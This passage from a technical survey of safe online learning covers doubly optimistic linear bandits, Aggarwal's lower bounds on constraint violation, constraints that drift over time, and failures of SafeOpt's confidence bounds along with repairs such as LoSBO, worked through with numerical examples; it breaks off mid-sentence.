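The same idea works in linear bandits, where the learner must also estimate the reward. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (2022) takes what it calls a soft view of constraints and proposes a doubly optimistic method, with optimistic estimates of both the reward and the constraints. The learner plays the action in the optimistic set with the highest upper bound on the reward. ROFUL, the algorithm of Hutchinson and colleagues, starts from the same action but scales it back before playing it.

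Let $w_t=\beta_t\|x_t\|_{V_t^{-1}}$ be the uncertainty at the action played. By the same argument as for ROFUL's target, the true reward of $x_t$ is at most $2w_t$ below the best safe reward. Its true constraint value is at most $2w_t$ above the limit. Regret and total excess are therefore both at most

$$2\beta_T\sqrt{2dT\log\Big(1+\frac{TL^2}{\lambda}\Big)}.$$

For a learner that satisfies the constraint in every round, the leading 2 in the corresponding regret bound becomes $2+2/b$, which is 22 when the slack $b$ is 0.1.

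Under a mild structural assumption, *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* proves a much smaller regret bound, a power of $\log T$. The best action in a polytope is a corner, where a particular group of limits holds with equality, and the proof shows that optimistic play identifies the right group in most rounds. The learner may still misjudge the corner's exact location, but slightly overshooting it adds to the violation, not the regret. The violation cannot be made this small in general, because in the two-case example any learner with regret well below $\sqrt T$ in the first case must exceed the limit by a total of order $\sqrt T$ in the second.

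In the paper's simulations, the doubly optimistic method's violation was considerably smaller than the reward that earlier methods gave up by being pessimistic about the limits. The method's main drawback is computation, because it maximises over a non-convex set in every round. The paper leaves faster approximations as an open question.

### The OSOCO simulation

Hutchinson and colleagues compared the two requirements directly when they tested OSOCO. One competing algorithm was drift-plus-penalty, which Hao Yu, Michael Neely and Xiaohan Wei proposed in 2017. It keeps a running balance of how far the learner has overstepped the limit and steers away from the limit more strongly as the balance grows. Hutchinson and colleagues ran it with the loss weight $V$ set to the recommended $\sqrt T$ and to a conservative $0.01\sqrt T$.

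Actions were points in the unit disc, and the loss in each round was $3\|x-v_t\|^2$ for a target $v_t$ drawn at random from the square $[-1,0]^2$. The constraint was $-x_1-x_2\le0.8$, and the noise parameter was 0.01. The list of settings has $-x_1+x_2$ instead, but the average target easily satisfies that constraint, so lowering the loss would not require violating it. If the targets are uniform, their average is $(-0.5,-0.5)$, where the constraint value is 1, and the best safe action is about $(-0.4,-0.4)$. Always playing the average target would exceed the limit by 0.2 in every round and give an average loss 0.06 lower than that of the best safe action.

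Over 30 trials, drift-plus-penalty with the recommended setting had the lowest regret but violated the constraint considerably. With the conservative setting, it violated the constraint very little, but its regret was substantial. Both versions of OSOCO came second on regret and did not violate the fixed limit. When the limit instead varied randomly around 0.8, they did not violate it on average.

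The simulation was easy for OSOCO. The row of the constraint has length $\sqrt2$, and the learner was given this exact value as its bound $S$. Every action within $0.8/\sqrt2\approx0.566$ of the origin is therefore known to be safe before any readings, and the best safe action is about 0.566 from the origin. With the parameters in the appendix, OSOCO can play that action scaled by about 0.99 in the first round, so the experiment shows little about how much a small slack hurts performance. It is also a weak test of the statistical part of the guarantee, because the penalty term $\sqrt\lambda S\approx2.83$ makes up nearly all of the confidence radius and the noise contributes less than 0.06 even for 100,000 rounds.

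The theory for drift-plus-penalty also assumes that the learner sees the whole constraint function after each round, whereas OSOCO needs only one noisy value of it. Some of the difference in regret may therefore come from better feedback rather than from allowing some violation.

### What noisy readings cost

Even when violation is allowed, Aggarwal's lower bound still applies if the readings are noisy and the learner knows no action with slack. Any algorithm that guarantees $\sqrt T$ regret must then incur violation of order at least $\sigma\sqrt{T\log T}$. Violation here means budget violation, the largest total overspend over any stretch of consecutive rounds.

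The proof compares two worlds. The action is a number $x$ between 0 and 1, the loss is $-x$, and the constraint value must not be positive. For a small known slope $\rho$, it is

$$\gamma^A(x)=\rho(x-1)\quad\text{in world A},\qquad\gamma^B(x)=\rho x\quad\text{in world B}.$$

In world A every action is safe and 1 is the best. In world B only 0 is safe, and it lies exactly on the limit. The learner may know all of this, including that 0 is safe in both worlds, but it does not know which world it is in. If it subtracts $\rho x_t$ from its reading, the result is normal with mean $-\rho$ in A and 0 in B, so no choice of action makes the readings more informative.

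Let $Z$ be the average of $1-x_t$ over the run. In A, the expected value of $Z$ is the regret divided by $T$, so a learner with low regret has $Z$ near 0. In B, the violation is $\rho\sum_tx_t$, so a learner with little violation has $Z$ near 1. But $Z$ depends only on the readings and the learner's own randomness, and the readings look similar in the two worlds. Reweighting the runs in A by their likelihood ratio turns averages in A into averages in B. The mean square of this ratio is $e^{T\rho^2/\sigma^2}$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

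$$1-\frac{\text{violation in B}}{\rho T}\ \le\ e^{T\rho^2/(2\sigma^2)}\sqrt{\frac{\text{regret in A}}{T}} .$$

Suppose that an algorithm guarantees a violation of at most $\mathcal B$ in every problem. For $\rho=2\mathcal B/T$ the left side is at least 1/2, so the regret in A is at least

$$\frac T4\,\exp\Big(-\frac{4\mathcal B^2}{\sigma^2T}\Big).$$

For a million rounds and $\sigma=0.1$, this gives:

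| Guaranteed violation | Regret at least |
|---|---|
| 50 | 92,000 |
| 100 | 4,600 |
| 120 | 790 |
| 150 | 31 |

Regret of 1,000, which is $\sqrt T$, requires a violation of about 117. (The earlier figure of 370 left out the constants.) If the violation is guaranteed to be of order $\sqrt T$, such as the 100 in the table, regret must grow in proportion to $T$. The logarithm appears because the learner must rarely mistake A for B. A learner that makes this mistake and stays near 0 can incur regret of up to a million, so the chance of the mistake must be about one in a thousand to keep expected regret near 1,000. A longer horizon requires a smaller chance and therefore more evidence, and under B the learner violates the constraint while gathering it.

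The penalty disappears if readings are exact, because a single exact value identifies the world, or if a known action satisfies the constraint with a fixed margin. World B has no such action, so the second condition rules out the pair of worlds, and methods like OSOCO then achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms, without any violation. A fixed constraint and a known safe action are not enough without one of these conditions, since B has both.

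Aggarwal also gives an algorithm, LEDGER, that matches the lower bound in its dependence on $T$. It keeps a running total of the noisy constraint values, resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative, and penalises the constraint more heavily as the total grows. LEDGER adds signed values because summing only the positive parts would count noise as violation. With $\sigma=0.1$, that sum would grow by an average of 0.04 per round, reaching 40,000 after a million rounds, even if the learner stayed exactly at the limit and never broke it.

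The constants in the upper and lower bounds are far apart. With a unit interval of actions, slopes of at most 1 and $\sigma=0.1$, LEDGER's theorem bounds the regret after a million rounds by about 4,400 and the violation by about 108,000, compared with a lower bound near 100. Part of the difference arises because LEDGER also handles constraints that change in every round, which adds to its bounds even when the noise is tiny.

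### Doing without a strictly feasible action

Drift-plus-penalty also depends on slack, but its analysis requires only that some action satisfies the average constraint with a margin $\varepsilon$ (Slater's condition), and the learner need not know which action it is. Such an action lets the algorithm reduce its accumulated violation by $\varepsilon$ per round. The bound on cumulative violation is of order $\sqrt T/\varepsilon$, so it becomes useless as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero.

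Yu, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*, remove the requirement that some action satisfy the constraints with a margin. Their result applies to constraints drawn independently from a fixed distribution, which the learner sees in full after each round. Their algorithm subtracts a small amount from the balance in each round, which keeps the balance under control even if no action has any margin, but the subtracted amounts count towards the true violation. The amount in round $t$ is $G/\sqrt t$, where $G$ bounds the constraint values, plus a term that adapts to the size of the penalties. Over $T$ rounds, the $G/\sqrt t$ terms add up to about $2G\sqrt T$.

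The resulting regret is $O(\sqrt T)$ and the cumulative violation is $O(\sqrt T\log T)$, both in expectation and with high probability. For strongly convex losses, the regret falls to $O(\log T)$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the violation bound is about 14,000, while the older bound is 10,000 for a margin of 0.1 and 100,000 for a margin of 0.01.

The logarithm is probably at least partly inherent to the problem. A constraint that varies randomly around a fixed mean hides that mean just as a noisy reading does, so Aggarwal's two-world argument seems to apply here too, which would make a factor of $\sqrt{\log T}$ unavoidable. The older bound is consistent with this because it holds $\varepsilon$ fixed while $T$ grows.

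### A budget that can be repaid, or a limit that cannot be crossed

For a resource that can be saved and spent later, budget violation is the storage capacity needed. Suppose a battery buffers an energy allowance, starts full and can be recharged from later savings, but not beyond its capacity. If the overspend in five rounds is 3, −1, 2, −5 and 1, the battery is short of full by 3, 2, 4, 0 and 1 units after each round, so a capacity of 4 is enough. The budget violation is also 4, the total of the first three rounds. The final total, 0, would understate the capacity needed, and the sum of the positive excesses, 6, would overstate it. Aggarwal's bound on expected budget violation therefore also bounds the expected capacity a designer has to provide. A credit line that the learner repays from later savings works the same way.

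For such resources, requiring feasibility in every round wastes money. The cautious learner in the two-case example gives up 1,000 units of reward to avoid an overspend of 100, which a reserve could cover.

Total violation does not show how the excess is spread over the rounds, and with optimistic play most of it comes early, when the learner knows least. The learner in the one-dimensional example goes 47 percent over the limit on its first optimistic play. In a dose-finding trial, that play would be a dose given to a patient, and lower doses for later patients would not undo the harm. Later caution also cannot undo a drone crash or a beam shutdown triggered when a loss monitor passes its threshold. In these cases the learner must satisfy the constraint in every round, and someone has to supply a starting action with real slack.

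Some limits lie between these extremes because they include a safety margin. If a power line rated at 100 units can carry 105 without damage, an operator can require per-round feasibility at 105 and still measure regret against the best action at 100. A starting action at the rated limit then has a slack of 5, and the learner can use OSOCO's scaling step with the higher limit. This works only if the margin is real and no one else has used it up.

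## Constraints that change over time, 2023–2026

When a constraint changes during the run, old readings become less useful, and an action that was safe earlier may become unsafe. The guarantees a learner can still make depend on how the constraint changes and whether the learner sees the change before acting.

In the easiest case, the learner sees the current constraint before acting. *Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning* schedules sensors that share a wireless link so that the age of each sensor's latest data stays below a deadline in every round. The controller observes the state of the channel before it divides up the airtime, so it can compute the safe set. It moves a gradient-descent proposal to the nearest point of that set, plays it, and takes the next gradient step from there. By the usual analysis of projected gradient descent, its regret against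 any fixed action that is safe in every round is at most $\frac32DG\sqrt T$, even if an adversary controls the channel. Here $D$ is the diameter of the action set and $G$ bounds the gradient norms. The guarantee holds only while some safe action exists, which depends partly on the learner's earlier choices. It covers only the modelled age of the data, so individual packets can still arrive late.

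### Random limits around a fixed mean

Hutchinson and colleagues extend OSOCO to constraints $A_tx\le b_t$, where the pair $(A_t,b_t)$ is drawn independently each round from the same unknown distribution. After acting, the learner sees only $A_tx_t-b_t$, which equals the average constraint at $x_t$ plus a random term with mean zero. The learner can therefore treat the variation as measurement noise and run the same algorithm. The algorithm's expected regret against the best action that satisfies the average constraint is $\tilde O(d\sqrt T)$, and the constraint holds in expectation in every round, meaning $\mathbb E[A_tx_t-b_t]\le0$. As with a fixed constraint, the learner must know a safe action and its slack, here under the average constraint.

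The learner's action can still exceed the limit in an individual round. Suppose the limit on a one-dimensional action $x$ is 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability, and the loss is $-x$. The average limit is 0.5, so the learner's actions approach 0.5 and exceed the limit by 0.1 in about half of all rounds. To be safe in every round, the learner would have to stay at or below 0.4, the lowest possible limit.

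The learner may not be able to find that lowest limit from its readings. Aggarwal compares two problems. In the first, the readings are exact and the limit is 0.4 or 0.6 at random in each round. In the second, the limit is always 0.5 and each reading is off by $+0.1$ or $-0.1$ at random. The learner reads $x_t-0.5$ plus or minus 0.1 in both problems, so it behaves the same way in both. When the limit varies, the first action above 0.4 breaks it with probability at least 1/2. A learner that may break the limit with probability at most $\delta$ can therefore go above 0.4 with probability at most $2\delta$. With $\delta=0.05$, it has at least a 90 percent chance of never going above 0.4. It then loses at least 0.1 in every round of the problem with the fixed limit, or 100,000 over a million rounds. The methods for fixed constraints avoid this loss only because they assume that all variation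 in the readings is measurement error.

A learner that knows the noise is normal with a given standard deviation can tell such problems apart, but only slowly, because the noise blurs the extreme values of the limit. For fixed noise, Aggarwal proves that regret and the sum of positive excesses cannot both stay below the order of $T(\log\log T/\log T)^2$. This rules out rates such as $T^{0.99}$ in the long run, but the bound is weak at ordinary horizons. With $\sigma=0.1$ and a million rounds, the explicit bound is only about 22.

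### Slow drift with exact values

Now let the constraint $g_t(x)\le0$ change from round to round, by at most $v$ at any action. Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025), in *Safety in the Face of Adversity*, give what they describe as the first guarantee of zero violation in every round for this problem. The learner sees the whole functions $f_t$ and $g_t$ after it acts. Their simplest algorithm plays

$$x_t=\arg\min_{x\in\mathcal X} f_{t-1}(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_{t-1}(x)+v\le0 .$$

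The action $x_t$ is safe because $g_t(x_t)\le g_{t-1}(x_t)+v\le0$. The learner needs a known safe action for the first round, and in every round some action must satisfy the constraint with at least a fixed margin $\Gamma$.

Hamoud and colleagues measure regret against the best safe action in each round. Suppose the constraint can change by at most $v$ per round, and let $V$ be the total change in the losses over $T$ rounds plus $vT$. Their regret bound is of order $\sqrt{VT}$ for strongly convex losses and $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ for convex ones. If the loss is fixed, $v=0.0001$ and $T$ is one million, then $V$ is 100 and the bounds are about 10,000 and 46,000, ignoring constants.

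A direct argument gives a smaller bound for this algorithm. The best safe action of round $t$ exceeds the previous round's limit by at most $v$. Moving it a fraction $2v/(\Gamma+v)$ of the way towards an action with margin $\Gamma$ is enough to satisfy the tightened constraint, and this costs at most $2vDG/\Gamma$. If $V_f$ is the total change in the losses, the regret after the first round is at most

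$$2V_f+\frac{2DG}{\Gamma}\,vT ,$$

for any convex losses. With a fixed loss, $D=G=1$ and a margin of 0.1, this is 2,000 over a million rounds.

In general, a safe learner cannot avoid regret of order $vT$ over $T$ rounds. Suppose the loss is $-x$ and the limit on $x$ could fall by $v$ in the next round. A safe learner has to stay $v$ below the current limit, so if the limit never falls, it loses $v$ in every round. Regret can therefore be sublinear only if $v$ shrinks as $T$ grows.

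Solving a constrained problem in every round can be slow, so Hamoud and colleagues also give a faster algorithm. It minimises $f_{t-1}+\lambda_tg_{t-1}$ and adjusts the penalty $\lambda_t$ after each round. The learner lowers the penalty in small steps to avoid unsafe actions. When the penalty is too low, the learner raises it in one large step, because the next action must be safe.

That large step can make the learner retreat much further than necessary. For example, if the loss is $\frac12(x-1)^2$ for actions between 0 and 1 and the limit falls from 0.5 by 0.0001, the learner needs to retreat by 0.0001, but the step size in the theorem makes it retreat by 0.0032. It recovers in the next round if the limit stays the same. For strongly convex losses the regret bound has the same order as before, but for convex losses it grows to $V^{1/7}T^{6/7}$, or about 268,000 with the numbers above.

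### Drift seen through noise

Noisy readings make drift much more expensive. Suppose that a limit moves by up to $v$ per round and that each round gives one reading of it with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. If the learner averages the last $n$ readings, the noise contributes an error of about $\sigma/\sqrt n$. The limit may also have moved by up to $nv$ since the oldest reading. A short window leaves too much noise, while a long one includes outdated readings. The two errors are equal when

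$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}=nv,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n=\Big(\frac{\sigma}{v}\Big)^{2/3},$$

and each is then $\sigma^{2/3}v^{1/3}$.

With $\sigma=0.1$ and $v=0.0001$, the best window is 100 rounds, which gives a noise error and a drift error of 0.01 each. A window of 10 rounds would leave a noise error of 0.032, and a window of 1,000 rounds would allow a drift error of 0.1. The error shrinks towards zero as readings accumulate if the limit is fixed, but it never falls much below 0.01 when the limit drifts. A learner that stays 0.01 inside the limit loses about 10,000 over a million rounds, 100 times the unavoidable loss with exact values.

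The regret is of order $T\sigma^{2/3}v^{1/3}$, which is again sublinear only if $v$ shrinks as $T$ grows. If the limit moves by a total of 1 over $T$ rounds, then $v=1/T$ and the regret is of order $T^{2/3}$. Keeping the regret at order $\sqrt T$ requires $v$ to be at most about $T^{-3/2}/\sigma^2$. For a million rounds and $\sigma=0.1$, that is $10^{-7}$ per round, or a total movement of 0.1.

These figures allow for one standard error of noise. To be right in all of a million rounds with probability 0.95, the learner needs a margin of more than five standard errors, which raises the noise part from 0.01 to over 0.05. The confidence radius of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues does not help because it assumes the unknown vector stays fixed.

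When the constraint is fixed, OSOCO can ignore directions that the losses do not favour, because what it has learned about them stays true. Under drift in several dimensions, a learner that keeps playing in one direction gradually loses its knowledge of the others, and it has to measure them again if the losses change. It also cannot count on its starting action staying safe, because at $v=0.0001$ a slack of 0.1 may be gone after 1,000 rounds.

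### A safe set that can shrink

*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) adapts SafeOpt to functions that change over time. Its algorithm, TVSafeOpt, uses a kernel that depends on both the action and the time, so older readings count for less. The kernel serves the same purpose as the averaging window. The learner must know a bound $L(t)$ on how much any function can change from round $t$ to the next.

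SafeOpt intersects each new confidence interval with all earlier ones, which is invalid if the function has changed. TVSafeOpt first widens the earlier interval on both sides by the bound on how much the function can change per round. For example, if the interval for an action's safety value is 0.20 to 0.40 and the bound is 0.01, it becomes 0.19 to 0.41. Intersecting this with a new interval of 0.22 to 0.45 gives 0.22 to 0.41. If later readings do not raise the lower end, it falls by 0.01 per round. After about 20 rounds it drops below zero, and the action can no longer be certified safe from its own interval.

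The certified set can therefore shrink, and if it becomes empty, the algorithm stops. Li and colleagues prove that, until then, every certified action is safe in every round with probability at least $1-\delta$. A machine that has to keep running would need a different fallback.

They guarantee near-optimality only after the functions stop changing. The benchmark is the best action the learner could reach from its seed if it subtracted the usual error plus the total allowed change from every safety value. If the seed's safety value is 0.5 and the functions can change by at most 0.0001 per round, the total allowed change exceeds 0.5 after 5,000 rounds, and the benchmark is then the seed itself.

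In a synthetic test, the safe region was a disc that moved back and forth, so the seed action was sometimes unsafe. SafeOpt still classified it as safe at those times, while TVSafeOpt did not and had 77 percent lower regret. In a simulation of three gas compressors with changing demand, TVSafeOpt's certified sets contained 74 percent fewer violations than SafeOpt's, but they covered 40 percent less of the true safe region, and TVSafeOpt had 75 percent higher regret.

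Some certified actions in the compressor test were unsafe, even though the theorem guarantees their safety with high probability. One possible reason is that the bounds on the rate of change are hard to estimate. Li and colleagues describe a version without these bounds in the appendix on their experiments. It uses only the model's lower bounds, and the theorem does not cover it.

### Converging to the safe set from outside

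*Online Learning under Adversarial Nonlinear Constraints* (Kolev, Martius and Muehlebach, 2023) allows unsafe actions in some rounds. The learner sees a constraint's value and gradient only when its action reaches or crosses the constraint's limit. It then moves as nearly as possible in the direction that lowers the loss while shrinking every current violation at a set rate. The violation in round $t$ is at most of order $1/\sqrt t$, and regret is $O(\sqrt T)$ against the best fixed action in the final safe set.

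The constraint may change by at most order $1/t$ in round $t$. These changes can add up to order $\log T$, so the constraint need not converge. Each safe set must also respect the linear limits that the learner has inferred from its earlier violations. Without this requirement, the final safe set could be far from the learner's early actions, which would add to its regret.

The bound on violations has large constants. For a linear constraint with slope 1 and actions within distance 1 of the origin, it is about $265/\sqrt t$, which stays above 1 for roughly 70,000 rounds. Kolev and colleagues also simulated a two-player game with ten shared limits for 4,000 rounds. The largest violation shrank at the predicted rate, but the share of violated constraints levelled off at about 20 percent.

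For slow drift, *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) bounds cumulative violation by order $\sqrt{Tv}+Tv$. With $v=0.0001$ and $T=10^6$ rounds, the bound is 110, ignoring constants.

### Limits that an adversary chooses

If the constraint can change arbitrarily and the learner sees it only after acting, a safe learner can be forced into linear regret. Suppose the action $x$ lies between 0 and 1, the loss is $-x$, and an adversary sets the upper limit on $x$ to 0.1 or 1 in each round. A learner that must be safe in every round can never play more than 0.1, since the limit might be 0.1 in that round. If the adversary chooses 1 every time, the best fixed action is 1, and the learner's regret is at least 0.9 per round, or 900,000 over a million rounds.

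Allowing a failure probability $\delta$ hardly changes this. The adversary could first set the limit to 0.1 in any round, so in every round the learner can exceed 0.1 with probability at most $\delta$. Its average loss is still at least $0.9(1-\delta)$ per round. More data would not help, because past limits carry no information about the next one.

Allowing some violation helps only if the learner is compared with a suitable benchmark. *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025) describes a result by Mannor and co-authors in which the benchmark is the best fixed action that satisfies the constraint on average over the whole run, even if it violates the constraint in some rounds. They showed that no algorithm can keep both its regret against that action and its cumulative violation sublinear. Later researchers therefore compare the learner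 with an action that satisfies the constraint in every round.

In the example with limits of 0.1 and 1, a safe learner has linear regret although the best fixed action satisfies the constraint in every round. But a learner that may violate the constraint can play 1 until the limit first drops to 0.1 and never exceed 0.1 afterwards. It violates the constraint once, by 0.9, and has no regret, because the best fixed action cannot exceed 0.1 either if the limit is ever 0.1. If the learner saw each limit before acting, it could avoid that violation.

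## When the model behind the guarantee is wrong, 2021–2026

The probability $1-\delta$ in a safety guarantee accounts only for unlucky noise. The proof assumes everything else, including the form of the constraint, the bounds on its slope and on the noise, and the safety of the starting action. If one of these assumptions is false, a learner with $\delta=0.05$ may violate the constraint in far more than 5 percent of runs, and its confidence intervals may be no wider than usual. This can happen when the constraint drifts, but also when it never changes.

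### Assumptions that can fail

A bound $S$ that is too low can cause a violation in the first round. With slack 1 and $S=1$, the learner treats every action up to 1 as safe, but if the true slope is 2, the constraint value at action 1 is 2.

A false assumption about the starting actions has the same effect. Sridharan and Yoo assume that all actions of length at most $b$ are safe, and so discard every parameter vector longer than 1, since such a vector would make one of these actions unsafe. If the assumption is false, the learner may discard the true vector, and later readings cannot restore it. The readings may then rule out all remaining candidates too, leaving the confidence set empty. The pessimistic set then contains every action, because no candidate remains under which an action would be unsafe. An implementation should therefore stop when its confidence set is empty.

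Errors in the noise model are harder to notice. If each disturbance lasts for 25 rounds, 1,000 readings are worth about 40 independent ones, and the true standard error is five times what the learner calculates. If a sensor always reads 0.05 too low, the noise does not have mean zero, and averaging cannot remove the error. A learner with a limit of 1 then settles at a true value of about 1.05.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

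The assumption of linearity matters most when the learner moves beyond the actions it has tried. Suppose the true constraint is

$$0.5x+0.5x^2\le1,$$

so the limit is at $x=1$. The learner believes that the constraint has the form $ax\le1$ with $|a|\le5$, so it explores in $[-0.2,0.2]$, where every action is safe. It takes half of its readings at each end of this range. The true values there are 0.12 and −0.08, and the best line through the origin has slope 0.5. Without a margin for error, the learner would certify actions up to $x=2$, where the true constraint value is 3.

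The confidence margin prevents this only while the learner has little data. The table uses the noise level and settings of the first numerical example ($R=0.05$, $\lambda=0.0025$, $\delta=0.05$) and assumes that the errors in the readings average out.

| Readings at ±0.2 | Largest certified action | True constraint value there |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 1.40 | 1.67 |
| 1,000 | 1.75 | 2.41 |
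| 10,000 | 1.91 | 2.78 |

More data in this range only make the learner more certain of the wrong slope. The poor fit is detectable, because the readings lie 0.02 above the fitted line on average, which is more than 12 standard errors after 1,000 readings. But the standard algorithms do not check the fit, and a check would find nothing if the constraint were exactly linear up to 0.2 and bent upwards only after that.

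Continued updating helps if the learner starts moving outwards early. Suppose the learner is maximizing $x$ and, after 10 readings, begins playing the largest certified action in each round. Without noise, it plays 0.87, measures a steeper slope than predicted, and then plays 0.85, 0.87 and 0.89. It approaches 1 from below because each reading near the limit shows the slope there.

A learner that first takes 1,000 readings near the origin starts by playing 1.75. The old readings outweigh the new one, so it next plays 1.59, where the true constraint value is 2.05, and it needs more than 300 further rounds to get back within the limit. Updating corrects the model only after the learner has played the unsafe action.

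### How often SafeOpt's bounds fail

SafeOpt does not assume a line, but its confidence intervals need a bound $B$ on the norm of the unknown function. The norm belongs to the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of functions that one can build from weighted sums of the kernel. With this bound, the intervals $\mu_t(x)\pm\beta_t\sigma_t(x)$ hold in all rounds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for

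$$\beta_t=B+\frac{R}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{2\log\frac{\det(I+K_t/\lambda)^{1/2}}{\delta}} .$$

For a linear function the norm is the length of its row, so $B$ plays the part of $S$.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that, to their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced $\beta_t$ with a heuristic, usually a constant of 2, 3 or 4, because the theoretical values were too cautious to use. They generated 100 random functions with norm 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each. With $\beta_t=2$, the true function left the confidence band somewhere in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882. Where there are no data, the band is only ±2 wide, but a function of norm 10 can reach 10.

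They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on one of these functions. With $\beta_t=2$, 2,862 runs included an unsafe action. With $\beta_t$ computed from the formula, using the true norm and $\delta=0.01$, none did. When they gave the algorithm a norm of 2.5 instead of 10, 1,338 runs were unsafe, although the theorem would allow about 100.

That function was the worst of the 100, and the table gives the results for all of them. Performance is how far the recommended action's value lies above the safety threshold, as a percentage of the largest margin any action achieves. The last row shows LoSBO, a repair that Fiedler and colleagues propose.

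| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that could not start | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, $\beta_t=2$ | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, $B=2.5$ | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, $B=10$ (true norm) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, $B=20$ | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.02% | 90.9% |

The theorem limits the failure rate to 1 percent for each function, so an average below 1 percent at $B=2.5$ does not show that the guarantee holds for the one function a user has. Choosing a very high $B$ is not a good solution either, since at twice the true norm two thirds of the runs never got started.

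An error in the kernel can also break the guarantee. Fiedler and colleagues tested a length scale four times too long, which made the model expect a smoother function. They reported unsafe actions in 12.57 percent of all runs and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43 percent) for the worst function. These figures cannot both be right, because the average cannot exceed the worst case, but both are far above 1 percent.

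Few users could supply the correct norm. A single bump of height 3 has norm 3 if the kernel's variance is 1. Adding a second bump of height 4 far away raises the norm to 5 but leaves the readings near the first bump unchanged. Fiedler and colleagues found no known formula for the norm that turns realistic prior knowledge into a number. The follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms in practice while it depends on a bound on the norm.

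### Certifying with a slope and a noise bound

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, uses the Gaussian process only to decide which certified action to try next. To certify actions, it needs a Lipschitz constant $L$ and a bound $E$ on the size of the noise. After a reading $y$ at action $x$, it adds every action $x'$ with

$$y-E-L\,d(x,x')\ge h .$$

This is SafeOpt's test with $y-E$ in place of the lower confidence bound. The same proof applies because $y$ exceeds $f(x)$ by at most $E$. The result holds with certainty, and a wrong kernel or $\beta_t$ can only make the search less efficient.

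In the curve example, the slope never exceeds 2.5 between 0 and 2. With exact readings and $L=2.5$, a learner that starts at 0.2 can certify 0.55, then 0.78, then 0.90, and it never passes 1. It needs no other assumption about the shape of the constraint between those points.

LoSBO still requires a valid Lipschitz constant $L$ and noise bound $E$. In the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues computed $L$ from the true function on a fine grid and added 10 percent, so LoSBO always had a valid constant. They argue that engineers can judge how fast a quantity changes much better than they can judge an RKHS norm. That seems right, but a constant that is too small would again lead to unsafe actions. Normal noise has no finite bound. With $E$ set to four standard deviations, the chance that the noise in some reading exceeds it is about 0.06 percent over the 20 rounds of these experiments but about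 27 percent over 10,000 rounds. Fiedler and colleagues also have no proof that LoSBO explores everything it could, and they suspect that it does not on some functions.

### Estimating the norm from data

Another approach keeps the norm but estimates it during the run. *PACSBO* (2024) proposed such an algorithm, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives a version with a safety theorem. In each round the learner generates many random functions that fit the readings so far, calculates their norms and uses one of the highest as $B$. A neural network supplies a second estimate, which can only raise the bound, so the theorem does not depend on that estimate.

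The theorem has two extra error rates, $\gamma$ and $\kappa$. With $\gamma=0.05$ and $\kappa=0.01$, the learner needs 130 random functions and takes the second-highest norm. If $\delta=0.01$, all actions are safe with probability at least 94 percent, with 99 percent confidence.

The proof assumes that the true function's norm is a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions. This is hard to justify for a particular robot or patient. The generated functions have random weights between $-\bar\alpha$ and $\bar\alpha$, and the user chooses $\bar\alpha$. A larger value gives larger norms and therefore a more cautious learner. The user no longer has to guess the norm directly, but choosing $\bar\alpha$ amounts to a similar guess. Tokmak and colleagues report that their method was safer and performed better than SafeOpt with a guessed norm, in simulations and on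 a real inverted pendulum.

### Widening the sets to allow for a wrong model

A learner can also admit that its model is only approximately right. Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, assume that the true function differs by at most $\epsilon$, at every action, from some function with norm at most $B$. They replace $\beta_t$ with

$$\beta_t+\frac{\epsilon\sqrt t}{\sqrt\lambda}.$$

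The extra term covers the error the mismatch adds to the estimate. It grows with $t$ because the mismatch, unlike noise, does not average out. The regret bound gains a term of order $\epsilon T\sqrt{\gamma_T}$, where $\gamma_T$ is the most information that $T$ readings can provide. Regret of order $\epsilon T$ is provably unavoidable. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and a million rounds, this unavoidable regret is about 10,000, ignoring constants.

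Their problem has no safety constraint, but the same correction works for a pessimistic set. In the linear case, the learner certifies $x$ if

$$\hat a_t^\top x+(\beta_t+\epsilon\sqrt t)\,\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}+\epsilon\le b,$$

where the last $\epsilon$ covers the mismatch at $x$ itself. For the curve above, the closest line on $[0,2]$ is about $1.33x$, which is off by up to 0.34. With $\epsilon=0.34$ and 1,000 readings at ±0.2, the learner certifies actions only up to 0.29, whereas without the correction it went up to 1.75. If it keeps moving outwards and measuring, it settles at about 0.44. It is safe, but it gives up more than half of the range from 0 to the true limit, in every round.

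To use this correction, the learner must know $\epsilon$ for all actions, including those it has never tried. Readings near the origin cannot show how far the model is off at $x=2$. Another algorithm by Bogunovic and Krause does not need $\epsilon$, but it learns by playing the most uncertain actions, which a learner often cannot certify as safe.

### A limit on the mean and a limit on the outcome

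Even when the model is correct, the guarantee may cover the wrong quantity. Most of the guarantees so far limit a mean, so a dose can meet the requirement even though some patients react badly to it. If the mean is exactly at the limit, about half of the outcomes will exceed it.

*Safety by Design*, published in August 2026, therefore puts the limit on the realised cost. In each round the learner sees a context, such as a patient's test results, and chooses a dose $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The cost is

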